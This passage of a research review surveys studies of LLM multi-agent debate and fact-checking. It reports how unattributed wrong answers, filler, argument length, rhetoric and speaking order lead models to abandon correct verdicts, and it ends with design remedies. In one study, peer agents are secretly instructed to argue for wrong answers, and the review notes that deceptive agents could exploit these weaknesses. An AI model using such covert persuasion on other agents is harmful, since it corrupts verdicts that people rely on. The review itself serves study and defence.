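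The answer is always the most probable option, with no random sampling, so chance can't explain a difference between the two readings. The table gives the harmful revision rates.

| Text before the second answer | Harmful revisions |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six lines naming an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Wrong answer from numbered people | 57.4% |
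| Wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer from named people in conversation | 66.8% |
| Wrong answer in a corrupted log | 67.7% |
| Wrong answer on an unknown web page | 74.8% |
| Wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |
| Wrong answer in a retrieved reference | 80.4% |

The models abandoned two-thirds of their correct answers when the prompt gave a wrong answer without attributing it to anyone. Attributing the wrong answer to a panel of experts raised this rate by 12.9 percentage points. Attributing it to numbered people ("Person 1", "Person 2") lowered the rate on average but raised it for two of the six models. Much of what other experiments count as conformity may therefore be a response to the answer itself, regardless of who gives it.

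Truly neutral text had a much smaller effect. The six reminders raised harmful revisions by 9.4 points over a simple request to double-check. Length doesn't seem to explain the increase, because six lines naming a nonexistent option did less harm than the reminders. The reminders began with an instruction to review the question carefully, so they may have worked as further requests to think again.

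The retrieved reference matters most for fact-checking, since many systems give their agents retrieved text. In this test, the "reference" stated an answer without evidence. Still, a reader could reasonably trust a reference more than an anonymous line of text, so some of the 80.4% may be a sensible response to an apparently reliable source. Giving up a correct answer because of a corrupted log is harder to defend.

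The clearest case of irrelevant persuasion in Hu and Qu's study comes from a test in which one prompt described the text as irrelevant. On two of the datasets, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B read six identical statements of a wrong answer, and only a short description of the statements' source varied. The models abandoned 97.0% of their correct answers with no description, 98.9% when the prompt attributed the statements to a retrieved reference, and 52.0% when it called them an unrelated random string. (These rates are not comparable with those in the table, which average over all the models and datasets.) For the same models and datasets, a request to double-check led to only 7.5% harmful revisions.

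With these two models, a single line stating the wrong answer led to a harmful revision rate of 91.6%. The rate fell to 74.7% with six identical lines, perhaps because so many copies looked suspicious. With named speakers, it rose from 51.3% for one speaker to 62.7% for six. Reading a verdict once in a log may therefore be enough for an agent to adopt it, and reading it several times may not make that more likely.

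Some of the harm probably came from disruption rather than from following the stated answer. When the six lines with no speaker named the correct option, the models still abandoned 25.7% of their correct answers, more than they did after the reminders. The lines gave them no wrong answer to follow, so the odd block of text must have disrupted their answers or steered them away from the option it named.

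The assertion with no speaker had a smaller effect when the questions had no answer options. It added 26.5 points to the rate of harmful revisions produced by a simple request to double-check, compared with 56.2 points in the main test. The overall rate of harmful revisions was higher than in the main test, at 75.4%, but the request alone produced about 49%.

These errors would be hard to detect from a model's confidence, because after a harmful revision the models gave their new answer an average probability of 0.92. The assertion with no speaker overturned between 52% and 70% of answers even when their initial probability was above 0.99. When asked to explain these revisions, the models argued from the content of the question in 95% of replies and hardly ever mentioned having reconsidered.

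These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and they had to answer immediately. In experiments by Soffer and colleagues, letting models reason first halved conformity. Susceptibility also varied widely among the small models. A wrong answer attributed to no speaker overturned 42.0% of Gemma-2-9B's correct answers and 91.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Within the Qwen family, the rate rose with model size.

### Rebuttals without reasons

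In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed. A simulated user then challenged one model with the other's answer, giving varying amounts of reasoning. The eight models included GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4. The first answer was right in roughly half of the cases, and the challenge was right in the rest.

| Challenge | Accepted overall | Accepted when the first answer was right | Accepted when it was wrong |
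|---|---|---|---|
| The other model's full argument | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| About half of that argument | 43.3% | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Its answer only, in the same impersonal format | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is X." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be X." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

Asking "Are you sure?" and suggesting an alternative answer was, on average, almost as persuasive as giving a full argument, and it was more persuasive for five of the eight models. Simply saying that the answer "should be X" was more persuasive than a full argument for all eight.

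This does not mean that the models ignored reasons. The impersonal challenges included an instruction to assess the material and consider the model's earlier analysis, and the casual ones did not. When the instructions were similar, acceptance rose from 24.1% with the answer alone to 56.1% with the full argument. The casual wording may also have worked as an order, because a model could take "The answer should be X" to mean that the user wants X. A peer in a debate has less authority to ask for that than a user does.

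The flat statement would do more harm to a more accurate agent than the balanced sample suggests. Suppose an agent disagrees with a peer on 100 claims and is right about 70 of them. At the average rates in the table, a full argument from the peer would overturn about 32 correct verdicts and fix 20 wrong ones, a net loss of 12 correct verdicts. The flat statement would overturn 53 and fix 28, a net loss of 25.

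### Reasoning about another problem

Agents in a debate read much longer messages than these. The researchers behind *The Cost of Consensus* tested whether it matters that the messages are about the right question. Teams of ten copies of one model answered hard arithmetic problems (GSM-Hard) or exam questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic (MMLU-Hard). They worked for three rounds, and the most common final answer won. What the agents read before revising depended on the condition:

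- In a debate, each agent read the answers and shortened reasoning of its nine peers.
- In the unrelated condition, it read reasoning about other problems from the same dataset.
- In self-correction, it saw only its own previous answer.

| Task and model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
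| Arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Exams, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Exams, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Exams, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

The first row covers 1,017 problems and each of the other rows covers 100 questions, all with three runs. For Llama, the differences between debate and self-correction are small enough to be due to chance.

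In five of the six rows, agents did worse after reading peers' reasoning about the question at hand than after reading reasoning about other questions. The right baseline for judging whether irrelevant text is useful is self-correction, in which the agents also revised twice but read nothing new. Compared with self-correction, unrelated reasoning raised Qwen's arithmetic score by 2.2 points, lowered Ministral's by 17.0, and lowered scores elsewhere by between zero and 4.0. With more random sampling, Qwen's gain shrank to 0.3 points, with unrelated reasoning at 61.0% and self-correction at 60.7%. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, unrelated reasoning scored 59.0% on arithmetic, close to debate's 58.6% and below self-correction's 63.0%.

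The first prompt limited the agents to four lines of working, so any second attempt gave them more room to calculate. The large gains over a single answer therefore have little to do with what the agents read.

Self-correction was also far cheaper. The next table gives the tokens read and written per question.

| Task and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 18,240 | 13,410 | 5,396 |
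| Arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 23,816 | 21,272 | 10,707 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 17,809 | 15,363 | 5,335 |
| Exams, Qwen2.5-7B | 17,401 | 14,067 | 6,170 |
| Exams, Ministral-3-8B | 28,631 | 21,729 | 12,831 |
| Exams, Llama-3.1-8B | 18,723 | 15,500 | 7,009 |

(The published output counts for unrelated reasoning equal those for self-correction exactly in all six rows, which is unlikely if the researchers measured them separately. The totals in the middle column may therefore be estimates.)

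Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, mostly input tokens (15,812 of the 18,240 for Qwen on arithmetic). Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, was the exception to debate's poor results. On 100 exam questions, it scored 90% after debating and 87% after self-correction, with debate using 1.6 times as many tokens. The researchers did not test this model with unrelated reasoning.

The unrelated text consisted of coherent solutions to similar problems, so an agent could have borrowed a method of calculation or a clearer way of setting out its work. That might explain why the text helped Qwen with arithmetic. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest shuffled sentences or random tokens as a stricter control.

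Agents do not seem to have copied answers from the unrelated text. On the exam questions, their answer matched the most common one in the messages they had read 24% to 25% of the time, about the rate expected by chance with four options. In the debates, it matched 70% to 86% of the time. The models in Hu and Qu's study often adopted an answer that was stated without reasons, but these agents could see that the letters in the unrelated text belonged to other questions.

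For Qwen on arithmetic, unrelated text hardly increased harmful revisions either. In the last round, agents that read it changed 7.1% of their correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 6.9% in debate and 6.2% in self-correction. Ministral was much less stable on arithmetic, and its agents changed 70% of their correct answers to wrong ones in the last round of debate.

Irrelevant text also made agents more likely to run out of space before stating a final answer. In an earlier run on the exam questions, which limited each answer to 350 tokens, unrelated reasoning had left 48.6% of Ministral's answers unusable by the third round, compared with 30.3% in self-correction. The figures were 26.7% and 13.2% for Llama, and 20.8% and 14.0% for Qwen. The exam results in the tables come from a second run with a limit of 1,024 tokens, where Ministral no longer had this problem. A fact-checking system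 with a tight output limit could lose correct verdicts in the same way, even if no agent changed its verdict.

### Filler in place of an argument

Using filler as the control text avoids giving the model useful content. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used filler to test whether models respond to a peer's argument or just to receiving another message. The debates were about opinion questions from surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for boys than for girls. At selected points, two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, rated their own earlier statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). They rated them once after the peer's real message and once after a neutral sentence about procedure, repeated to roughly the same length.

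When the peer disagreed and the model disagreed in return, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after the real message. Inkling's averages were 6.97 and 6.84. When the peer strongly agreed, whether the message was filler or real made almost no difference to either model. So the content of the disagreement, not its length, weakened Qwen's support for what it had written.

Qian took no rating without a message, so the filler's exact effect is unknown. It can have lowered Qwen's average rating by no more than about a third of a point, because that average was at least 6.65 after filler in every group of turns, on a scale that ends at 7. Such a small effect fits the modest effect of neutral reminders on the small models. But the questions have no correct answers, and a lower rating is not a change of verdict. Models switched to a different answer in only about 5% of turns in these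 debates.

### Irrelevant sentences in fact-checking evidence

None of the four experiments above asked a model to check a claim against evidence, so they only suggest what might happen in claim verification. A few fact-checking studies are closer to this task, although none of them simply adds irrelevant sentences to good evidence and compares the verdicts.

Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, damaged the evidence for 190 claims in each of four languages. The evidence for each claim was the text of a fact-checking article, without the sentences that gave away the verdict. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B then each judged the claims without debate. The results below are for Llama in German, at the milder of two levels of damage.

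| Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Intact | 70.5% |
| 40% of sentences replaced with random German sentences | 66.8% |
| 40% of sentences deleted at random | 49.5% |
| Sentences closest to the claim edited to mislead | 30.5% |

Random sentences did the least harm, in German and in general. Replacing sentences did much less harm than deleting them, which is strange because both remove evidence. The scoring may explain this. In these languages, the dataset has no supported claims, and Shah reports counting a verdict as correct only if it was "refuted". A model that has lost much of its evidence may reasonably answer "not enough evidence", which counts as an error. Padding the text back to its original length might make the model more likely to give a definite verdict without helping it read the evidence any better. The result therefore suggests that random sentences do little damage to this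 score, but not that the model ignores them.

Poor search results can lower accuracy much more, even for a recent model. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 63 AVeriTeC claims under three conditions with the same prompt. It was right on 51 claims with no evidence, 55 with the annotators' evidence, and only 24 with passages from a simple keyword search. On 55 claims about climate, the drop was much smaller, from 38 with no evidence to 33 with the search results.

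The drop can't all be attributed to irrelevant persuasion. With no evidence, the model must have answered many of the AVeriTeC claims from memory. If the search then returned on-topic passages that didn't settle a claim, "not enough evidence" was a defensible verdict on those passages, even though it didn't match the label. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that read weak evidence carefully from one that was persuaded by misleading passages.

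Pavlíček and colleagues ran a test that separates these cases better. For each of their 300 AVeriTeC claims, they prepared a second set of at least eight passages that were written for other claims but shared words with the claim being checked. A judge should usually decline to decide based on these passages. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge still reached a decision on 43 claims (14%), and the 27-billion-parameter judge on 21 (7%).

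Irrelevant passages probably caused only some of these decisions. The smaller judge's verdict matched the label on 27 of the 43 claims, and matched its own verdict with the proper evidence on 33. The judge may have already known the answers, or a passage may have happened to be relevant to the claim. The main test mixed similar passages with the real evidence for every method, so it doesn't show how much they reduced accuracy.

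Adding agents gave little protection against irrelevant text. The Tribunal, in which two agents propose quotations and an auditor checks them, reached a decision on 38 claims when the smaller model filled every role and on 25 when the larger model was the auditor. The Tribunal must base each verdict on a quotation, so all of these decisions relied on passages written for other claims.

One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. One of the passages was an answer about an unrelated story, which said that a statement had appeared on a prank website called React 365. Both proposing agents quoted this as a reason to reject the claim, apparently because it also contained the number 365. The auditor, a copy of the same model, agreed that the claim came from a prank website, and the Tribunal returned "refuted". A program had checked that the quotation was real, but not that it was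 about the claim. The larger auditor rejected the same quotation, and both single judges left the claim undecided.

This example shows irrelevant persuasion in claim verification with several agents, but the Tribunal's agents do not debate. In a debate, the other agents could have pointed out that the website was irrelevant to the claim, or they could have adopted the verdict. A confident "refuted" with a quotation resembles the retrieved reference that overturned four in five correct answers in Hu and Qu's study. The discussions of AmbiFC claims don't show which outcome is more likely.

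## How style, length and speaking order sway a verdict

Most messages in a debate argue for a verdict, but an agent may accept an argument for reasons unrelated to its evidence, such as how certain it sounds, how long it is, or when it appears. To measure these effects, researchers try to vary an argument's form while keeping its content the same. This is difficult because a longer or more confident argument often contains different reasons too.

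### A plain truth against a forceful falsehood

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one agent explain a true answer neutrally and another defend a false one emotionally. The agents answered questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, and could not reply to each other. A judge read the two answers in random order, chose one as correct and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The same model served as both agents and the judge.

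The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. The confidence-weighted version gives more weight to answers the judge is sure of:

CW-POR = Σ oᵢcᵢ / Σ cᵢ

Here, oᵢ is 1 if the judge picks the false answer to question i and 0 if it picks the true one, and cᵢ is the judge's confidence. To calculate cᵢ, Agarwal and Khanna divide the judge's rating by 5 and multiply the result by the probability that the model gives to the more likely of the two answers. In their example, a judge picks the false answer with a rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92. The table adds three invented questions that the judge gets right.

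| Question | Judge's choice | Rating | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False answer | 4 | 0.92 | 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736 |
| 2 | True answer | 5 | 0.95 | 1.0 × 0.95 = 0.950 |
| 3 | True answer | 3 | 0.70 | 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.420 |
| 4 | True answer | 2 | 0.60 | 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.240 |

The plain override rate is one in four, or 25%. The weighted rate is 0.736 / 2.346, or 31%, because the judge made its mistake with fairly high confidence. If its only mistake had been on question 4, the weighted rate would be 10%.

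The weighted rate does not detect a judge that is overconfident about everything. A judge that is completely certain of all its answers and wrong on a quarter of them scores 25%, which is better than the judge in the example.

Agarwal and Khanna tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and limited the answers to between 30 and 300 words. For most models, the weighted rate was lowest at 90 to 120 words. With longer answers, it rose again for Mistral 7B but stayed low for Phi-4 14B. Phi-4 also stayed the most confident when it was wrong.

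Not all of these errors come from persuasion. One question is about the full name of a Spanish football club, "Real" something, that wears white and black and helped to found La Liga. The correct answer is Real Unión, but the persuasive agent argued for Real Madrid, a mistake a judge could easily make without being persuaded. The study includes no plainly stated false answers or forcefully argued true ones, so its results can't separate the effect of style from that of the judge's own misconceptions.

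*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, June 2026) isolates style better. A model wrote a plain false statement for each of 1,142 questions, then rewrote it in eight styles, including clickbait, rumour, satire and propaganda. Three open models, each working alone, answered the questions with one of these passages in the prompt. Relevant false passages lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the task, but the style made little difference. If a model answered wrongly half the time after reading the plain statement, the published odds ratios imply that it would answer wrongly 40% to 56% of the time after reading the other styles.

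### Opponents, stronger arguers and rhetoric

In a debate, an agent usually reads several arguments at once. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that reads the answers of five peers and then gives the final answer, much as a coordinator does. Some peers had secret instructions to argue for a particular wrong answer, while the others simply answered the question.

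The task closest to claim verification is BBQ, which asks about the people in a short passage. Sometimes the correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on BBQ questions about gender and on science and mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro exam. GPT-4o also played the peers.

| Opponents among the five peers | BBQ, passage settles the question | BBQ, passage leaves it open | Exam questions |
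|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.5% | 97.4% | 53.8% |
| 1 | 93.0% | 97.8% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 91.0% | 96.3% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 65.9% | 82.7% | 41.2% |
| 4 | 49.7% | 38.3% | 29.3% |
| 5 | 38.8% | 16.7% | 19.5% |

On BBQ, accuracy fell sharply once the opponents became a majority. Each added opponent replaced a peer that might have given the correct answer, so the table shows the combined effect of more opposition and less support. The prompt also told the agent to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", so an agent that followed its peers was partly following instructions.

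Opponents swayed the reasoning model o4-mini less than GPT-4o. On questions about race that the passage answered, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 99.5% with no opponents to 71.7% with five, while GPT-4o's fell from 99.2% to 51.6%.

Ko and colleagues also studied what they call perceived expertise by changing which model wrote the wrong arguments; no peer displayed any credentials. With three opponents on BBQ, a Qwen2.5-7B agent was right 75.0% of the time when the opponents were copies of itself, 69.7% when they were the larger Qwen2.5-14B, and 67.0% when they were GPT-4o. A Qwen2.5-14B agent was right 78.9% of the time against the 7B model, 69.4% against copies of itself, and 72.4% against GPT-4o. Stronger models thus tended to argue more effectively for wrong answers, though the 14B agent was less accurate against copies of itself than against GPT-4o. The experiment doesn't show whether the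 agents responded to better reasoning or to more fluent or familiar wording.

In another test, three opponents stressed their credibility, their logic or the emotions at stake. These styles did not further lower the 7B agent's accuracy. Appeals to credibility and logic lowered the 14B agent's accuracy on the exam questions. On BBQ, all three styles lowered its accuracy by up to 7 points when the passage left the question open, but had no effect when the passage settled the question. Rhetoric might therefore reduce accuracy most on claims whose correct verdict is "neutral". The true effect of style could be larger, because opponents in the comparison condition were already told to sound persuasive and, in some prompts, authoritative.

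### Longer arguments

Ko and colleagues lengthened a single opponent's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. The Qwen2.5-14B agent's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 71.9% on gender questions that the passage answered, and from 91.4% to 81.2% on the equivalent race questions. Its accuracy hardly changed when the passage didn't answer the question. On exam questions and tasks about choosing software tools, accuracy for either size of model fell by no more than 2.7 points.

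In one case, an agent read a passage about a man and a woman who came to a crisis centre. The man had just started counselling, and the woman was "an experienced therapist who was able to help". The question was who provides counselling. Several peers gave the correct answer, the woman, in one sentence each. The opponent argued in five sentences that the passage did not contain enough information, and the agent agreed with the opponent. An agent checking a claim could similarly move from a justified "supported" to "neutral" because of one long, cautious message.

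A longer argument usually contains more reasons, so these results don't show that length itself persuades. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning or Rambling?* by padding arguments with meaningless text. Qwen2.5-7B first answered an exam question correctly on its own. Hunyuan-7B, a reasoning model, then argued for a wrong answer, and Qwen answered again. In some conditions, Qwen also saw the "thinking" that Hunyuan had written before its argument, or other text in its place. The replacement texts included meaningless filler and a repeated conclusion, each as long as the thinking it replaced.

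| Text added to the argument | Share of correct answers changed to the persuader's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Blank filler | 62.3% |
| Random word fragments | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

Blank filler accounted for 16.0 of the 19.5 points that real thinking added. In other experiments, filler had a much weaker effect without an argument, so it may work mainly by making an accompanying argument look more substantial.

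Further tests separated length from repetition. Increasing the blank filler from 20 to 1,000 tokens raised the persuasion rate from 47.0% to 67.8%. With the total length fixed at 362 tokens, the average length of the real thinking, restating the conclusion once among the filler raised the rate to about 73%, and restating it ten times gave about the same rate.

Content still matters. In the last row of the table, adding Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking on the same question made the argument less persuasive than adding nothing. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or conflicting reasoning, but the thinking may also have pointed towards the correct answer.

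These detailed tests used one pair of small models, and Qwen had to reply with a single letter. The correct answer was always option A, and the persuader's answer was always option D. Swapping these positions changed the rates, but the ranking of models stayed similar. In the wider study, models that could think before replying were harder to persuade, by an average of 10.4 points when they saw the persuader's thinking.

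Longer messages do not always have more influence in a live debate either. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) told some agents to behave like extraverts and others like introverts. The extraverted agents generally wrote longer justifications but did not consistently gain influence. Making two weaker agents more extraverted shifted influence 3.9 points towards the stronger agent they were debating.

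### Speaking order can look like persuasion

A group's verdict can also depend on the order in which agents speak. After testing style, Becker and colleagues ran debates among three copies of one model (Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B). One or more agents read a plain false statement, but none was told to deceive. The questions tested common sense, moral judgement and factual knowledge. The debates used only statements that two models had confirmed as misleading, so the harm was greater than an average false passage would cause.

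The agents spoke in the same order in every turn, and a random draw decided which of them read the false statement. When a single misinformed agent spoke first, peers that disagreed with it adopted its answer in 0% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and the task. When that agent spoke last, they did so in 24% to 62% of cases.

This difference may come partly from how the adoption rate is calculated. Suppose A, B and C speak in that order, and each can read what came before. If C is misinformed, A and B give their first answers before seeing C's, so their first chance to adopt C's answer is in their second turn. If A is misinformed, B and C have read its answer before they first speak. A peer that A convinces immediately never gives a different answer, so it can't be counted as adopting A's answer later. The rate covers only peers that have already read A's argument and disagreed, so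 it can be low even if the first speaker has a lot of influence.

The rule for choosing the group's answer can also make an agent look more persuasive than it is. Becker and colleagues define consensus as the last speaker's answer in the final turn. Suppose A and B correctly say that the ban on cycling across a bridge refutes a claim, while C has read a false web page and says "supported". If C speaks last and nobody changes their mind, the consensus is "supported", whereas a majority vote would return "refuted". With one misinformed agent, voting was 6 to 13 points more accurate than consensus on moral questions for all three models, and on common-sense questions for GPT-OSS. Most of that gap came from debates in which the misinformed agent spoke last. When all three agents had read the false statement, consensus was about as accurate as voting or up to 9 points more accurate.

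A misinformed agent also has more opportunities to change its peers' answers because it disagrees with them more often. It disagreed with its peer in 50% to 93% of pairs, compared with 7% to 39% for an agent that had not read the false statement. But peers that disagreed with the misinformed agent were no more likely to adopt its answer than that of another agent they disagreed with. Suppose both kinds of agent persuade a quarter of the peers that disagree with them. A misinformed agent that disagrees with 80 of 100 peers would change 20 answers, and an agent that disagrees with 20 would change 5. The misinformed agent would look four times as persuasive, although its arguments were no more convincing.

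Becker and colleagues also compared the debates with a vote by three agents that had the same mix of passages but did not discuss them. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than this vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. With two or three misinformed agents, discussion followed by a vote was up to 24 points more accurate, although Llama gained on only some tasks.

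Xu and colleagues found that speaking first gave a model more influence over the group's answer. Each group had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The stronger model spoke either first or last in each of four rounds, and then the group took a majority vote. They tested ten pairs of models on four sets of exam questions. For some questions, the stronger and weaker models had given different answers alone and the group settled on one of those answers. In these cases, the group chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Across all questions, the group's accuracy was 68.8% when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last, compared with 62.3% for the stronger model alone.

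These findings are easier to reconcile because the studies measured different things. Xu and colleagues compared the group's answer with the answers the models had given alone, so they counted peers that the first speaker convinced immediately. The adoption rate leaves those peers out. A majority vote also favours an agent that wins over both peers early, whereas the consensus rule favours the last speaker. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who rearranged answers that agents had written independently and found that those placed later had more influence. Speaking first can shape what the other agents write, even if later text in a prompt carries more weight. An advantage for the first speaker would also fit the hospital-discharge results, if the best-informed agent spoke first there.

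### When persuasive skill helps a judge

Persuasive skill can also make a judge more accurate if both sides have it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this in the older form of debate, where a judge decides between two sides. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations matched the text. For comparison, the judge could question a single adviser, which argued for an assigned answer that was correct half the time.

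| Help for the judge | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and having a model select the one most likely to convince the judge. Greater persuasiveness made the judge more accurate in debates, because it helped the side with the correct answer more than its opponent, but less accurate when the judge heard only a single adviser.

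Khan and colleagues found that length and speaking order biased model judges. To control for this, they gave both debaters the same word limit and had the judge read every debate twice, swapping the debaters' positions the second time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) later applied the method to claim verification in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims from a set of 121 as true or false, before and after three rounds of discussion with either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser. The models could cite reference sources. The last two rows of the table combine the published results for subgroups.

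| Help | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Single adviser | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| *Adviser argued for the correct answer* | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| *Adviser argued for the wrong answer* | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |

A single adviser had a large effect, helping people when it was right and hurting them when it was wrong. People did best with an adviser that was right, better than with a debate, but they could not reliably tell when it was wrong. At these rates, if the adviser were right about 70% of the time instead of half, people would do as well with it as with the debate, and better if it were right more often than that. This is a rough estimate, since people might trust a more accurate adviser more, but it shows that the advantage of debate depends on how often a single adviser would be wrong.

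Debate also protected correct judgements. Among people with mainstream views, the harmful revision rate was about 13% after a debate and 36% after talking to the single adviser. Their final accuracy was 71.1% with debate and 55.9% with the adviser. For the sceptics, it was 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment had no comparison group that simply reconsidered the claim, so some of the 6.9-point overall gain from debate may come from a second look.

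When judging with debate, GPT-4o was 69.8% accurate and Qwen2.5-7B was 70.7% accurate, about the same as people. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 78.5% when it took on the background and beliefs of one of the human judges and the debaters knew that background. Rahman and colleagues also tested model judges on climate claims, but the results for people cover only COVID-19 claims.

Helpful persuasion differs most clearly from harmful persuasion in whether the correct answer has an equally skilled advocate who can reply. Agarwal and Khanna also presented both sides, but only the false side could argue forcefully, and neither could answer the other. Most of Ko and colleagues' opponents outnumbered or outwrote the peers that disagreed with them. The judge also needs a way to check what the debaters say, such as verified quotations or cited sources. Such checks are more important when agents deceive deliberately,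 because those agents can exploit every weakness described here.

Even a fair debate may help less when "neutral" is a possible verdict. In both studies with human judges, the judges chose between two answers, one of which was correct. If the evidence doesn't settle a claim, the right verdict is "neutral", but one debater argues for "supported" and the other for "refuted", so making both more skilled doesn't help the judge reach it. If the evidence does settle the claim, two equally polished cases can make it look unsettled, as may have happened with DebateCV's judge before training.

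## Design changes that reduce conformity and distraction

Design changes that reduce conformity or distraction can also do harm, because an agent that resists its peers also resists their corrections. In the MMLU-Pro debates among small models, discussion changed more majority answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, so a rule that blocked every change would have lowered accuracy.

Coordinators and the Consilience controller mainly change which agents speak and which evidence the group receives. The changes below mostly affect how agents or programs weigh what they read.

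| Change | Failure it targets | Tasks in the tests | Main added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring arguments in a graph | Repeated arguments that count several times | True-or-false claims, forecasts | Several model calls per claim |
| Naming a ground before switching | Adopting an answer without its reasons | Medical exam questions | About 9% more tokens |
| Choosing which peers an agent reads | Pressure from a wrong majority | Mathematics, exam questions | A trained controller |
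| Keeping a numerical record of belief | Changes of mind that nobody can trace | Opinion debates | Extracting and scoring each argument |
| Diverse first answers and stated confidence | Missing answers, and guesses that count fully | Mathematics, exam questions | More samples, and training |
| A trained rule for overturning votes | Correct minorities that lose the vote | Mathematics, exam questions | Labelled examples |

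### Argument graphs, tested on claims

An argument graph puts the claim at the top and the supporting and attacking arguments below it. Each argument has a score between 0 and 1, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a verdict. A person can then see which argument determined the verdict and challenge its score.

Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, merge graphs that several agents have built separately. If two agents make similar arguments for or against the same point, a program combines them into one and averages their scores. The strengths w of all the attackers then combine as follows, and so do those of the supporters:

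F = 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂) … (1 − wₖ)

A claim's score starts at v₀. It rises to v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ) if the supporters' total, vₛ, is larger than the attackers' total, vₐ, and falls to v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ) if the attackers' total is larger.

In the paper's example, both agents start the claim at 0.5. The first has a supporting argument of 0.8 and an attack of 0.2, which puts the claim at 0.80. The second has a different supporting argument of 0.4 and scores the same attack at 0.7, with two further arguments supporting the attack, which puts the claim at 0.29. After merging, the attack has a strength of 0.56 and the two supporting arguments for the claim combine to 0.88, so the claim ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.66. The attack counts once even though both agents made it, which protects against an argument that spreads by repetition. However, averaging weakens the second agent's attack even if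 that agent was right about its importance.

The test claims were forecasts from the websites GJOpen and Metaculus. Some agents could also use newspaper abstracts published before each question closed. Merging had mixed results. In one set-up, Llama-3 alone was right on 81% of the Metaculus claims, but merging its graph with that of any of four other models gave 61% to 68%. In another set-up, Llama-3 alone was right on 75% of the GJOpen claims and Gemma on 57%, and merging their graphs gave 76%. Gorur and colleagues combined agents that read different newspapers, but did not compare them with one agent that read both.

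One type of agent sorted the abstracts by whether they supported, attacked or did neither, and discarded those that did neither. Of these remedies, this is the most direct defence against neutral text. This type of agent scored 63% to 79% on Metaculus but 29% to 49% on GJOpen, and was left out of the merged groups by Gorur and colleagues, who suspect that news abstracts rarely have the structure of an argument.

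*ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adds a tournament. One model writes arguments for and against the claim, and a judge picks the more persuasive of each opposing pair. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from their matches, gives each argument a strength θ such that argument a beats argument b with probability θₐ / (θₐ + θ_b). The system averages this strength with the judge's separate score for the argument, then applies the same kind of formula as above. The judge makes one comparison when there is one argument on each side, and 20 when there are two on each side and two layers of arguments.

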